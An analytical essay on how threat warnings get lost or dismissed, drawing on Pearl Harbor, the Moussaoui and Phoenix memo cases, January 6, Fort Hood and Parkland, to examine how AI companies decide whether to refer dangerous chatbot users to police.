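*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) presents a mathematical model of warning that treats dependent sources as a single source, and applies it to Pearl Harbor. The US Navy had two radio stations listening for the Japanese fleet. In the model, one has a 70% probability of being reliable and the other 90%. If the stations failed independently, there was only a 3% chance that both were out of action, so when neither heard the carriers, the carriers were very probably silent.

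When Japan's aircraft carriers went silent on the radio before Pearl Harbor, the Office of Naval Intelligence concluded that they were in their home ports. Another listening station would not have corrected that error, because analysts had misread the silence. The senior officials who read MAGIC, the decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages, had a similar problem, because each assumed the others agreed.

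Reviewers on a trust and safety team can easily all miss the same information if they start from the same summary. The dozen or so OpenAI employees who reportedly debated Van Rootselaar's account may have each judged it independently, or most may have agreed with one colleague's judgement. Asking reviewers for their opinions before they see anyone else's is a simple precaution, though it doesn't correct assumptions they already shared.

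### A model of the decision to warn

In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, an analyst keeps choosing between alerting a decision-maker and waiting for more evidence. The model has four parts:

1. The analyst estimates the things that will stay fixed during the crisis. At Pearl Harbor these were the carriers' target and whether they would sail straight to it.
2. Each new signal changes the estimate of where the carriers are, with an allowance for unreliable sources.
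3. The analyst projects forward from those positions to work out when the carriers could reach each target.
4. The analyst compares the cost of an alert now with the expected cost of waiting, given how much time the defenders would need.

The Pearl Harbor illustration starts on 27 November 1941, the first day of radio silence, and moves forward in half-day steps. Blum and Paté-Cornell used documents of the time to estimate a starting probability of 85.5% that the carriers were heading for Manila Bay and 9.5% that they were heading for Oahu, where Pearl Harbor lies. A fleet crossing the open ocean would be as silent as one in port, so each quiet half-day made an attack on Oahu a little more likely. On 6 December the model's estimate of the chance of an attack there within a week was still only 2.5%. Yet the model had recommended an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack,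 because the loss would be so great.

That recommendation depends heavily on the values that Blum and Paté-Cornell chose. They treated a surprise attack on Oahu as 100,000 times as bad as an alert, and they admit that only their own sense of history justifies the figures. Under the referral rule, with q at 100%, that ratio justifies an alert at a probability of just 1 in 100,000. With a threshold that low, an analyst would hardly need the roughly 14,000 probability estimates that the illustration required. They also acknowledge that the model cannot show whether its starting estimates are wrong. Their more durable point is that it can be rational to act on a danger one thinks unlikely, and that an analyst who warns only of the most likely attack will neglect some of the worst ones.

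An AI company should be careful about borrowing from Blum and Paté-Cornell's model. It assumes that an attack will come sooner or later, so no alert is ever false, "only premature". Almost none of the people whom a trust and safety team reviews will ever attack anyone, and deciding whether to escalate is difficult mostly because of the harm it can do to them.

The model's treatment of waiting applies better to AI companies. Waiting is worthwhile while new evidence keeps arriving, but it becomes dangerous as the time left to respond runs out. A company that bans a user without making a referral stops receiving evidence from that account, so it takes on the risk of waiting without most of the benefit.

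### What a false alarm costs

At worst, a false alarm gets someone killed. In December 2017 a caller who wanted to send armed police to a house in Wichita, Kansas, falsely reported a shooting and hostages there. An officer killed Andrew Finch, an uninvolved man who had come to his front door. An AI company referring a user to the police can say that it has only the user's words and doubts them, which should make the visit calmer. There are no published figures on how often AI referrals lead to injuries, so the remaining danger is unknown.

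Lesser harms are easier to document. 박 reports that the man in Florida posted $100,000 bail and lost his job at an investment bank. He pleaded guilty, so his case is a poor example of a false alarm, but the same could happen to an innocent user before anyone established that the threat was empty.

Every referral also takes some privacy from the user, even if the police never visit. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) found that Anthropic had filed at least nine police reports during the year about threats to its staff and offices. Five of these concerned threats in Claude conversations, and the company gave the police identifying information about the users even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible. The referral rule can justify reporting a doubtful threat if the possible loss is large enough. But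 in these cases Anthropic was protecting its own people, while any mistake would harm the user. It would be useful to know whether the company reports equally doubtful threats against strangers.

Some users may respond to reporting by no longer talking about violent thoughts. There is no direct evidence of this for chatbots. The closest evidence comes from psychotherapy. After a California court ruling in the 1970s, many American states required therapists to warn potential victims. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared states with and without such laws and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have kept quiet, or therapists may have avoided patients who seemed dangerous. The estimate is surprisingly large given how few killers are in therapy, and states differ in many ways besides this law, but it is still a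 reason to doubt that more reporting always means fewer deaths. Chatbot users may also behave differently from patients, since some of them would never have told a person.

Large numbers of weak reports can also do harm. American law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, a national clearing house that received about 36 million reports in 2023 and passes them on to the police. Shelby Grossman and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed people throughout this system for *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (2024). The police officers they interviewed were overwhelmed and struggled most to decide which reports to investigate first. Two reports, each of a single uploaded image, could look identical even though only one of the uploaders was abusing a child. Many reports also lacked details that would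 have helped officers choose.

The total number of reports fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies could bundle related reports. Counted by incident, it was still about 29 million. More detection will only add to investigators' load unless they can handle the extra reports. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, at least addresses both detection and investigation, with a new detection tool and support for investigators.

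Volume matters for the referral rule because weak reports take up time that officers could spend on strong ones. As the number of reports grows, q falls for all of them, including those about real threats, so a company that judges each case separately will underestimate the harm of referring a doubtful one. OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter, far fewer than the CyberTipline handles, so the fear of flooding the police is a weak reason for it to hold back a serious case. That fear would be a much stronger argument against a law that made every chatbot company report every violent message and punished only underreporting.

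## How the wording of a threshold decides cases

Reviewers usually decide whether to refer a case by comparing it with a written test. If the case lacks something the test requires, they can close it without estimating how likely an attack is, though they would need that estimate to weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks of a referral. Two American inquiries describe how this happened even though the people involved were already worried.

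### The warrant that nobody sought

On 15 August 2001, a manager at a flight school near Minneapolis phoned the FBI about a student, Zacarias Moussaoui. Moussaoui was training on a Boeing 747 simulator meant for airline pilots, but he had no pilot's licence and had paid at least $8,000 in cash. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006) calls the case agent "Henry", a pseudonym. Henry, who was a pilot himself, found it ominous that Moussaoui spoke of a "joy ride" but was most interested in the controls that let a computer fly the plane.

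Moussaoui had overstayed his permission to be in the country, so immigration agents arrested him the next day, before he could take another lesson. He could not convincingly explain the $32,000 in his bank account, and he refused to let anyone search his belongings, including a laptop. On 18 August the Minneapolis office told headquarters it had reason to believe that he and others were conspiring to seize an aeroplane, according to *The FBI's Handling of the Phoenix Electronic Communication* (Hill, 2002), a statement to Congress by the staff director of its inquiry into the attacks.

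To search the laptop, the agents needed either a criminal warrant or a warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). A criminal warrant required probable cause, which the Supreme Court defines as a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime, judged from all the circumstances. A FISA warrant required probable cause that Moussaoui was the agent of a foreign power, which could be a terrorist group. Headquarters thought the evidence was too weak for a criminal warrant. It also warned that a failed attempt would damage a FISA application, because the special court that hears them would suspect the FBI of using an intelligence law to rescue a criminal case. Minneapolis therefore chose FISA. After that, the argument was mostly about whom Moussaoui worked for, and much less about what he might do.

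On 22 August French officials linked Moussaoui to Ibn Khattab, a rebel leader in Chechnya. Headquarters replied that the Chechen rebels were not a "recognized foreign power". Hill found that this phrase has no meaning under FISA, which covers any international terrorist group. But the Minneapolis agents spent most of three weeks trying to connect the Chechens to al-Qaeda.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General judged headquarters less harshly. It found that the phrase was shorthand for groups the government had already named to the FISA court. Headquarters staff knew that the Chechens could qualify in theory, but thought it would take months to build a case for a new group. Henry mistook the shorthand for the law and asked colleagues who had said that a foreign power "has to be a named group". On either account, staff were applying a habit instead of the statute. When Congress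 passed FISA, its members had discussed whether two or three associates might count as a foreign power, but nobody at the FBI considered arguing that Moussaoui and his associates were such a group.

A second misreading followed when the headquarters supervisor handling the request, whom the inspector general calls Martin, told Minneapolis it had to show that Moussaoui was an "integral part" of a terrorist organisation. The law required it to show only that he was acting for or on behalf of one.

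Headquarters also judged the evidence one item at a time. While Moussaoui's companion was in jail, an imam told him by telephone that he had heard "you guys wanted to go on Jihad", and the companion told the imam not to talk about it now. Martin's superior wrote that the remark did not concern him "by itself". He also gave little weight to the companion's will, because many Muslims have one. Each item had an innocent explanation, but the legal standard required the FBI to weigh them together.

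Martin described the case orally to four FBI lawyers. He told them he thought the evidence was insufficient, and he gave none of them the 26-page memorandum from Minneapolis. They agreed with him. The FBI therefore never sent the request to the Justice Department office that prepared FISA applications, and no judge saw it. Once headquarters had ruled out FISA, the reason for avoiding a criminal warrant no longer applied, but nobody reconsidered seeking one. On 11 September, after the attacks, the FBI applied for and obtained a criminal warrant, using much of the evidence it already had along with the news of the attacks.

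The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* describes a conversation in which a headquarters agent complained that Minneapolis had worded its request to get people "spun up". The Minneapolis supervisor said that was his intention, because he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center. The agent dismissed the possibility and objected that nobody yet knew whether Moussaoui was a terrorist. The supervisor later told Hill's staff that he had no evidence about the World Trade Center and only wanted headquarters' attention. The agent did not remember the exchange. If the supervisor's account is right, he was talking about what Moussaoui might do, while the agent was mainly talking about what the FBI could prove.

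Fear of error helps explain why headquarters was so strict. The FISA court had never refused an application from the Justice Department's office, which an earlier review took as a sign that the office demanded more evidence than the law required. In 2000 the office told the court about errors in some 75 applications, and the court later banned one FBI supervisor from appearing before it. In June 2001 Martin warned Henry in an email that "a few folks" were "looking for scalps these days". FBI staff judged requests by what they thought the Justice Department would accept, and the Justice Department added its own margin of safety, so the threshold used in practice had risen above the legal one.

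The misreadings certainly kept the Minneapolis agents' request from being properly considered, but a correct reading might still not have produced a warrant. Coleen Rowley, the Minneapolis office's lawyer, alleged that probable cause was clear and that headquarters had sabotaged the request. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General rejected both claims. James Baker, who by then ran the office that prepared FISA applications, told the inspector general that the case was "not a slam dunk", though he could see ways to argue it. Moussaoui's belongings also contained no plan for the attacks. The 9/11 Commission thought that a maximum effort to investigate him could conceivably have led to the core of the plot, but only with quick help from Germany.

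### The criteria that analysts forgot

Staff can also make a loose test strict. DHS OIG's *I&A Identified Threats prior to January 6, 2021* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, examined a branch of the department's intelligence office. Its staff, called collectors, searched social media for threats and could publish short reports for the police and other agencies. The reports were supposed to be raw material without analysis. Under guidance from 2018, a collector could publish information on a reasonable belief that it met any one of three criteria:

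- It contained a true threat or incitement to violence, and not hyperbole.
- It improved the office's understanding of a known threat actor.
- It showed a risk of violence during a heightened threat environment.

A "true threat" is a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. American courts use the term to separate punishable threats from constitutionally protected speech. That is a demanding standard for passing information on, so the two alternatives mattered.

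On 29 December 2020 the office's counterterrorism analysts urgently asked the collectors for information about threats connected with 6 January, when Congress would certify the presidential election. By 3 January five collectors had recorded posts about using weapons and targeting the police and the Capitol. One collector found people sharing a map of the building's entrances and exits, and told a colleague he thought someone would try to hurt politicians. Two others discussed posts about storming Congress and hanging politicians, and agreed that these did not meet the threshold. The branch published nothing before the attack.

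The collectors mostly dismissed the posts as hyperbole because they did not think anyone could storm the Capitol. They were judging whether the threat could succeed, but the first criterion is whether the writer means it, and people can mean a threat that is likely to fail. Just Security's *FBI, DHS Failed to Take Jan. 6 Threats Seriously, Senate Report Says* describes a later Senate inquiry that reached a similar conclusion about the agencies. Officials had also expected protesters to fight counter-protesters, as had happened at earlier events, which is close to what Schelling called a poverty of expectations.

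Once the collectors had decided that a post was hyperbole, they stopped assessing it. DHS OIG found no evidence that they had considered the other two criteria. One collector found posts by the Proud Boys, a group involved in violence at two earlier protests in Washington, so the posts were obvious candidates for the second criterion. The third criterion was difficult to use because a senior official said the branch was not operating under a heightened threat environment, even though the wider office had issued more than 15 warnings of a heightened threat from domestic extremists.

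Earlier criticism had made the collectors cautious. In the summer of 2020, members of Congress and the press attacked the office for compiling intelligence on journalists and non-violent protesters during unrest in Portland, Oregon. Managers reviewed 366 reports from that summer and withdrew 23, about 6%. Twenty-two of the branch's 24 members told the inspectors that this scrutiny had affected how they approached 6 January. Some said almost anything had seemed reportable during the Portland protests, and that afterwards they were afraid to report. New leaders had also encouraged them to report a threat only if they were confident it was real.

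One collector's message from 3 January supports the interviewees' account, which matters because people interviewed after a disaster have a reason to blame their critics. The collector acknowledged that there were threats and added that "our threshold is just very high now", although the 2018 criteria still applied. Inexperience made the problem worse, as 16 of the 21 collectors had been in the job for less than a year and several described their training as inadequate.

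On 5 January a collector drafted a report about someone looking for a place where armed people could park in Washington. A colleague rejected it as hyperbole. The collector then called the department's lawyers, who said it met the guidelines. Supervisors still had to get a second clearance, which the office had required since October for reports related to the election. They asked for it about 17 hours after the lawyers confirmed their advice in writing, and some three hours after rioters broke into the Capitol. The office published the report on 8 January. Its staff had emailed threat information to some local partners before the attack, but a published report would have reached far more people.

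The episode is a warning for chatbot companies. Reviewers who get into trouble only for false alarms will demand more evidence than the written test requires. After a notorious miss, they may demand less. The company's published criteria would not reveal either change.

### OpenAI's old and new tests

OpenAI has not published the test its reviewers used in June 2025. O'Leary told the Canadian government that the newer, more flexible criteria take into account that a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence. This implies that the earlier criteria relied on those details, but she did not say whether a case needed all three.

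If the test had required a target, a means and a time, it would have excluded most real threats. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of future attackers mention a target to the chatbot, 50% mention a means and 20% mention a time. If the three details occur independently, only 6% of attackers mention all of them. Even if the details overlap as much as possible, that share cannot exceed the 20% who mention a time, the rarest detail.

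Specific details are an imperfect guide to whether a person is serious. Someone with a gun at home has no need to ask a chatbot about weapons, and an attacker may choose a date late or never write it down. But fiction can easily include a named victim, a weapon and a time.

A strict test does prevent false alarms. Suppose that 10% of harmless flagged users mention a target, 10% a means and 2% a time, again independently. Take the earlier example of 50,000 flagged accounts, ten of which belong to future attackers:

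| Test (invented figures) | Attackers referred | Harmless users referred |
|---|---|---|
| All three details | 0.6 | 10 |
| Any two details | 4 | 680 |

The looser test catches 3.4 more attackers but raises about 670 more false alarms, or nearly 200 for each additional attacker. If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the change is worthwhile when referring an attacker prevents the attack at least about 20% of the time. A company could reasonably hesitate to make that change. It could have fewer false alarms for each additional attacker if specialists read the cases with two details before referring any of them, which is roughly what OpenAI now says it does with difficult cases.

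Requiring a threat to be imminent causes a separate problem, because a threat becomes imminent shortly before the attack, when the police have the least time to investigate. Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after OpenAI banned her first account, so a reviewer who read "imminent" in its ordinary sense could have judged her dangerous and still correctly closed the case under the test.

OpenAI kept the word "imminent" in the criteria it described in April 2026, although it fits awkwardly with the new flexibility about timing. If O'Leary is right that the June account would now qualify, either staff are reading "imminent" broadly or the chats contained signs of urgency that the old criteria did not cover. A new reviewer who has only the written test might reasonably read the word more narrowly, as Henry did with "recognized foreign power".

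When OpenAI changed its criteria also matters. The experts did at least some of their work on them before the attack, but O'Leary didn't say when the more flexible wording was adopted. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the outlet asked when the changes took effect and that OpenAI had not answered similar questions the day before.

If the new wording came before the attack, OpenAI had recognised that its old test was too narrow while it still had time to apply the new one to closed cases. Its failure to reopen the June case would be a second missed opportunity, separate from the original decision. If the wording came after the attack, OpenAI wrote it knowing what Van Rootselaar had done. The claim that it would catch her account is then much less impressive, because the company may have fitted the test to her case.

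### Making a threat and posing one

Protective services and schools use threat assessment to judge whether someone may be moving towards violence. Practitioners distinguish between making a threat and posing one. Many people who make threats never act on them, and some attackers never threaten anybody. As far as the FBI knew, Moussaoui had made no threat. Henry worried about what Moussaoui had done, including the cash payment, the unusual training and the evasive answers.

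A test based on target, means and timing mainly detects stated plans. To judge whether a user poses a threat, a reviewer would also have to consider lasting grievances, a growing fixation on past attacks, attempts to get a weapon, and any return under a new account after a ban. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to look at patterns over time, so the company has accepted part of this approach. But it can see only what the user types, while relatives, teachers and the police may know whether the person has lost a job or bought a gun. The approach also has a serious drawback, because many lonely or mentally ill people have grievances and dark fixations, and very few of them will attack anyone.

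Companies can reduce that cost by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. The scheme below is an illustration and does not describe any company's practice:

| What the reviewer finds | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Violent language with no sign of intent | Close the case, or warn the user |
| A persistent fixation or grievance without a plan | Get a specialist's assessment, and alert a linked parent if the user is a teenager |
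| Preparation or an identifiable target, but no date | Make a non-emergency report to the police |
| A plan that the user may soon carry out | Make an emergency report to the police |

When a single threshold separates a ban from a police report, a case that narrowly misses it is treated the same as one that was never close. A graded scheme gives a worried reviewer something to request besides an emergency call, and makes it easier to express the degree of concern, which a yes-or-no test hides.

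OpenAI already has some of the middle responses. It has the parental alerts, and it said in April that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact whom it could notify when they might need support. That could help a user in distress who had already chosen a contact, but someone planning an attack has little reason to choose one.

Graded schemes can also fail. Reviewers may put every difficult case in a middle category to avoid deciding, and a non-emergency report may sit unread at a police station. Alerting a parent is risky if the parent is the intended victim, and Van Rootselaar killed her mother. The company would still need a person to choose the response, because the right one depends on more than how alarming the chats are.

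### What the law permits and requires

American law distinguishes between permission to disclose a conversation and a duty to disclose it. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids the providers it covers from disclosing the contents of users' communications. One exception allows, but does not oblige, a provider to give them to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

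Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. Congress passed it in 1986 with services such as email in mind, where a company carries or stores messages between people. A chatbot user instead writes to the company's own software. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown the Act applies to ChatGPT, but did not rule that the Act can never cover a chatbot.

Whether the Act applies could affect where a company sets its threshold. If it does, a company that reports a worrying user without an emergency risks breaking the law, so its lawyers have a reason to insist on something like imminence. They lose that reason if the Act does not apply, though other privacy laws and the company's own promises may still limit what it can disclose. Lee (2026), in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, a lawyer's commentary on Corley's ruling, concludes that companies can disclose chats at their sole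 discretion. That conclusion is too sweeping while the question is open, but the ruling may leave companies a lot of discretion.

The main argument for a duty to warn comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the 1976 ruling behind the therapist laws that Edwards studied. A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Whether calling the police is enough depends on the case.

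Mark Stacey, one of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, argued in October that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law, according to McIntyre. In its December motion, OpenAI also contrasted itself with a therapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person", Bot Mutiny reports. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a similar defence in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says in that case that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

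OpenAI has a strong point that its relationship with users differs from a therapist's with patients. A therapist is trained to assess a limited number of patients and can ask them further questions, while a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users and its employees read a tiny fraction of their chats. The two relationships are more alike once trained staff have read a user's chats and discussed whether that user is dangerous, as happened in June 2025. But a duty that began only when an employee read the chats would give companies a reason to read fewer of them.

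The lack of an identifiable victim is another obstacle for the plaintiffs. A target was also missing under OpenAI's referral test, but the two criteria serve different purposes. A therapist who doesn't know who is in danger has nobody to warn. The police could still have visited Van Rootselaar without knowing whom she might attack, so a missing name is a much weaker reason for not calling them.

Corley has not yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty. In Canada, the debate has been about whether Parliament should create one. In February, after ministers met OpenAI, Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation unless the company quickly changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Global News reported that Premier Eby called for a national minimum threshold, arguing that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own".

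In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memorandum to two federal ministers, McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes (2026) opposed making mandatory reporting the centre of a new law. They argued that it would require companies to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that is hard to reconcile with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and that a report to the police is a last resort. They wanted an independent regulator that could examine how companies flag content and what thresholds they use. They also cited California's Companion Chatbots Act, in force since January 2026, which requires safety protocols and crisis referrals for minors and lets families sue. They described that law as mainly protecting users, and said a duty to report dangerous users to the police would go considerably further.

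The two Canadian proposals address different problems. A national minimum would stop a company from quietly choosing a very high threshold, but its effect would depend on the wording. If Parliament required companies to report "credible and imminent" threats, the legal test would be much the same as the one OpenAI used to close the June case. If it required them to report every violent message, the police would receive a large number of harmless ones. A regulator could review a sample of closed cases to check whether reviewers were applying the test as written. That would have been useful at the Department of Homeland Security, where the guidance was reasonable but staff were using only a third of it.

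## What a warning loses as it passes between people and offices

A reviewer who applies the threshold correctly may still have to persuade someone who has not read the chats. That person sees only what the reviewer passes on, and sometimes only the parts of the reviewer's account that a third person has relayed.

In *Organizations* (1958), the management theorists James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws inferences from a body of evidence "and the inferences, instead of the evidence itself, are then communicated". Suppose an investigator reads 200 messages and reports that the user is "probably venting", although three passages worry her. Her manager, who never sees those passages, tells a director that the team found no threat. Nobody has lied, but the director can't check the conclusion and can only decide how far to trust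 the people who reached it.

Large organisations can't work without summaries, but each summary loses some information, and the losses build up. If a case rests on five facts, and each hand-off preserves any given fact 80% of the time, a fact has about a 51% chance of surviving three hand-offs. The chance that all five survive is less than 4%. Real losses are less random, because people drop what they consider unimportant, and they drop doubts more easily than conclusions.

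People also hesitate to pass on bad news. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested this in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). Each student volunteer learned that another participant should phone home about either good or bad news. When that participant arrived, volunteers passed on good news more readily and more completely than bad news. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum" about undesirable messages.

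The experiment is only loosely comparable to an office. The volunteers were talking to the person the news would hurt, whereas a manager who hears about a dangerous user has suffered no personal loss. But the manager may still dislike the news, because it means a difficult decision and perhaps an argument with the lawyers. An employee who expects that reaction has a reason to soften the message.

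### The radar echo north of Oahu

On the morning of 7 December 1941, two Army privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were operating a mobile radar set at Opana, near the northern tip of Oahu. Their shift ended at seven, but the truck to take them to breakfast was late, so they left the set on for Elliott to practise. At 7:02 an echo appeared, so large that Lockard wondered whether the set had broken. It came from aircraft approaching from more than 130 miles to the north.

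The privates phoned the Army's information centre after most of its staff had left at seven. Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot on his second shift there, took the report. He knew American bombers were due from California and assumed the echo came from them, so he told Lockard not to worry about it. The first bombs fell less than an hour later.

Tyler assumed the echo was the dozen or so bombers that were due, but Japan's first wave had more than 180 aircraft. Accounts differ on how much he heard about the size of the echo, and he did not ask. He did not tell the privates, Lockard and Elliott, about the bombers, because their flight was secret. They had seen the echo and could have objected that it was far too big for a dozen aircraft if they had known what he was assuming.

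An accurate report would not have stopped the attack, but it might have given gunners and pilots some minutes to prepare if someone with the authority to alert them could have reached them in time.

### The Phoenix memo

On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, sent a memo to headquarters and to agents in New York. He had noticed an "inordinate number of individuals of investigative interest" studying aviation in Arizona, and he suspected that Osama bin Laden was sending students to the United States to train. Williams described ten people the FBI had investigated. His main subject had told him to his face that the American government and military were legitimate targets, Hill reported to Congress. Williams asked headquarters to do four things:

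- compile a list of flight schools
- establish contacts at them
- discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies
- consider seeking visa information on foreign students who applied to the schools

Williams had addressed the memo to several supervisors, but the FBI's computer system sent it to a unit and then only to the person assigned to it. On 30 July an assistant in the Radical Fundamentalist Unit assigned it to an intelligence specialist because the specialist's was the first non-supervisory name on the list. The specialist thought it belonged to the Bin Laden unit. A specialist there did not want to take over the assignment but agreed to handle her own unit's response.

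The specialists discussed whether the visa proposal was legal and whether it amounted to profiling, but they did not ask a lawyer. They also did not know that in 1999 the FBI had asked the immigration service for similar information about students from one country. On 7 August they closed the assignment, noting that they would take no action for now but would return to it.

The specialist in the Bin Laden unit also emailed the memo to an analyst in Portland, Oregon, describing it as a theory with "Nothing concrete or whatever, but some very interesting coincidences". This was fair, since Williams had only a theory, and the analyst could read the memo for herself. But the specialist had told her how to read it before she began, and had sent it only for information. The analyst took no action.

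The chiefs of both units told Hill's staff that they did not see the memo before 11 September, and an audit of the FBI's records supported them. One chief received about 100 pieces of mail a day and left intelligence reports to his specialists. In late August, the same headquarters section held the Phoenix memo, the file on Moussaoui and information about two future hijackers who had entered the country. Hill found no sign that anyone had considered the three together.

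Williams was worried about bombs and hijackings and did not foresee suicide pilots. The 9/11 Commission doubted that prompt action on his memo would have uncovered the plot, but thought it might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously a month later. That modest benefit is a realistic one to expect from showing two weak cases to the same reader. A flight student who pays in cash is odd, but he is more worrying to someone who has just read that bin Laden may be sending students to flight schools.

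The search for one of the two hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, shows how a warning can lose its urgency but keep its facts. According to the 9/11 Commission, an FBI analyst told a New York agent by email that she wanted him to start as soon as possible, but she marked the formal request "Routine", which gave his office 30 days. New York assigned the search to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism request. He had checked some local databases and a hotel by 11 September, when he sent a request to Los Angeles.

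### The emails San Diego flagged

On 5 November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood, a base in Texas. The FBI had been reading his messages to Anwar al-Aulaqi, a radical cleric whom its San Diego office was investigating. A commission led by William Webster, a former FBI director, studied how the bureau had handled the messages. In *Lessons from Fort Hood* (Winter, 2012), the commission's deputy chair told Congress what it had found.

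In his first message, on 17 December 2008, Hasan asked whether Muslim soldiers who had killed fellow American soldiers would count as martyrs. The San Diego agent suspected that the writer was a military officer. On 7 January he asked the FBI's Washington field office to look into Hasan and included the full text of the two messages Hasan had sent by then. The Washington office had Hasan's own words, so uncertainty absorption can't explain what followed.

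Delay was part of the problem. The agent marked the request "Routine" because FBI policy reserved the faster labels for matters that needed action within 24 hours. He left the Washington office to decide what to do. A supervisor there read the request nearly 50 days later and assigned it to a Defense Department investigator on the office's terrorism task force, who did not open it for another 90 days. The investigator completed the whole assessment in four hours on 27 May, the day it was due.

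By then, staff in San Diego had read 12 more messages from Hasan and two replies from Aulaqi, but nobody there connected them with the man they had asked Washington to check. Their software could not link new messages to old ones, so they relied on memory and notes while reading nearly 8,000 documents in six months. The Washington investigator did not know that the database holding the messages existed. He believed Aulaqi had never answered Hasan, and he concluded that Hasan was not involved in terrorism.

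Army records misled both offices. In San Diego, a colleague of the agent read the abbreviation "Comm Officer" as "communications officer", when it meant "commissioned officer". The agent feared that Hasan could see intelligence reports, so decided not to circulate one about him. The Washington investigator saw praise for Hasan's research on Islam in his personnel file, but had no access to the disturbing files kept where Hasan worked and trained.

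The San Diego office considered the assessment "slim". The agent asked a Defense Department colleague to question the investigator instead of calling the Washington supervisor himself, because he did not want to be "the heavy". His reluctance was close to what Rosen and Tesser measured. The complaint changed nothing, and no written rule required either office to take the dispute higher.

The Webster Commission declined to guess whether better work would have prevented the shooting. None of the messages contained an overt threat, but Winter said the later ones could have undermined the assumption that Hasan was simply doing research. The commission blamed the FBI's policies, training and technology more than the people involved. The FBI has since abolished requests that leave the response up to the receiving office, and has begun linking email data automatically.

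A trust and safety team could easily repeat the San Diego mistake. A reviewer escalates a case on Monday, the user writes something worse on Wednesday, and on Friday a manager decides the case using only Monday's note. Software can attach new flags to an open case, and the manager can check for them before closing it.

### The call about Parkland

On 5 January 2018 a close friend of Nikolas Cruz's family called the FBI's tip line. She said Cruz had bought several weapons, had threatened his mother with a rifle and wanted to kill people, and that she worried he might shoot up a school. She had also contacted the police in Parkland, Florida. The FBI's deputy director gave this account to the Senate in *See Something, Say Something* (Bowdich, 2018), a month after Cruz killed 17 people at his former school.

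After the call, the operator searched the FBI's databases and found an earlier tip. In September 2017 a man in Mississippi had reported a YouTube comment in which a user called Nikolas Cruz wrote that he would become "a professional school shooter". Agents closed that case because they thought they could not identify the writer. According to CNN (2018), the agent in charge had not asked YouTube for a copy of the comment or told it to preserve the evidence. The January caller knew Cruz personally and had now supplied the identification the agents had lacked.

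The operator had connected the two reports, which nobody did with the Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui file. After she spoke to her supervisor, the FBI closed the matter. New Hampshire Public Radio (2018) reported that, under the bureau's protocols, staff should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and sent it to the Miami office.

It remains unclear what the supervisor heard. The House Oversight Committee's *Chairmen Gowdy and Goodlatte Release Key Takeaways from FBI Briefing* (2018) notes that neither the operator nor the supervisor documented the conversation, and Jefferson Public Radio (2018) reported that they later gave differing accounts of it. Better summaries would fix the problem if the operator left out the worst details, but not if the supervisor heard everything and misjudged it.

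Some information never reached the operator, who, according to the House Oversight Committee, asked none of the standard probing questions. Inside Edition's *FBI Releases Report Showing How They Ignored Warning Signs About Nikolas Cruz* describes a 136-page internal report which found that staff focused on collecting information quickly so that they could take the next call. In 2017 the tip line handled about 1.5 million calls and emails with a staff of just over 160, or more than 9,000 per employee.

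Hasan had asked ambiguous questions about religion, whereas this caller told the FBI the man's name, that he had weapons and had said he wanted to kill, and what kind of target he was likely to choose. Bowdich conceded that the bureau should have done more, but said nobody would ever know whether an investigation would have prevented the shooting.

### What the FBI changed, and what it measured

Within a month the FBI had doubled the number of supervisory agents who reviewed tips. In August it told a Florida congressman that it would add 12 supervisors and 50 other staff and introduce a two-tier review, according to Pacific Standard. Halvorsen (2019), the official then responsible for the tip line, told Congress in *Gun Violence Prevention and Enforcement* that the new staff had joined. She also listed training on threats to life, features for auditing calls, and a button that let operators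 request immediate review by a supervisor.

The operator who took the Parkland tip consulted a supervisor, so more supervision alone would not have kept the tip from being dropped. Better questions and a written record of what the two discussed address that failure more directly. The FBI's preliminary review recommended better training and documentation.

Halvorsen reported how much work the centre did, including more than 655,000 calls answered in 2018. She gave no figure for how many serious tips its staff had wrongly closed, before or after the reforms. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the reforms reduced such errors.

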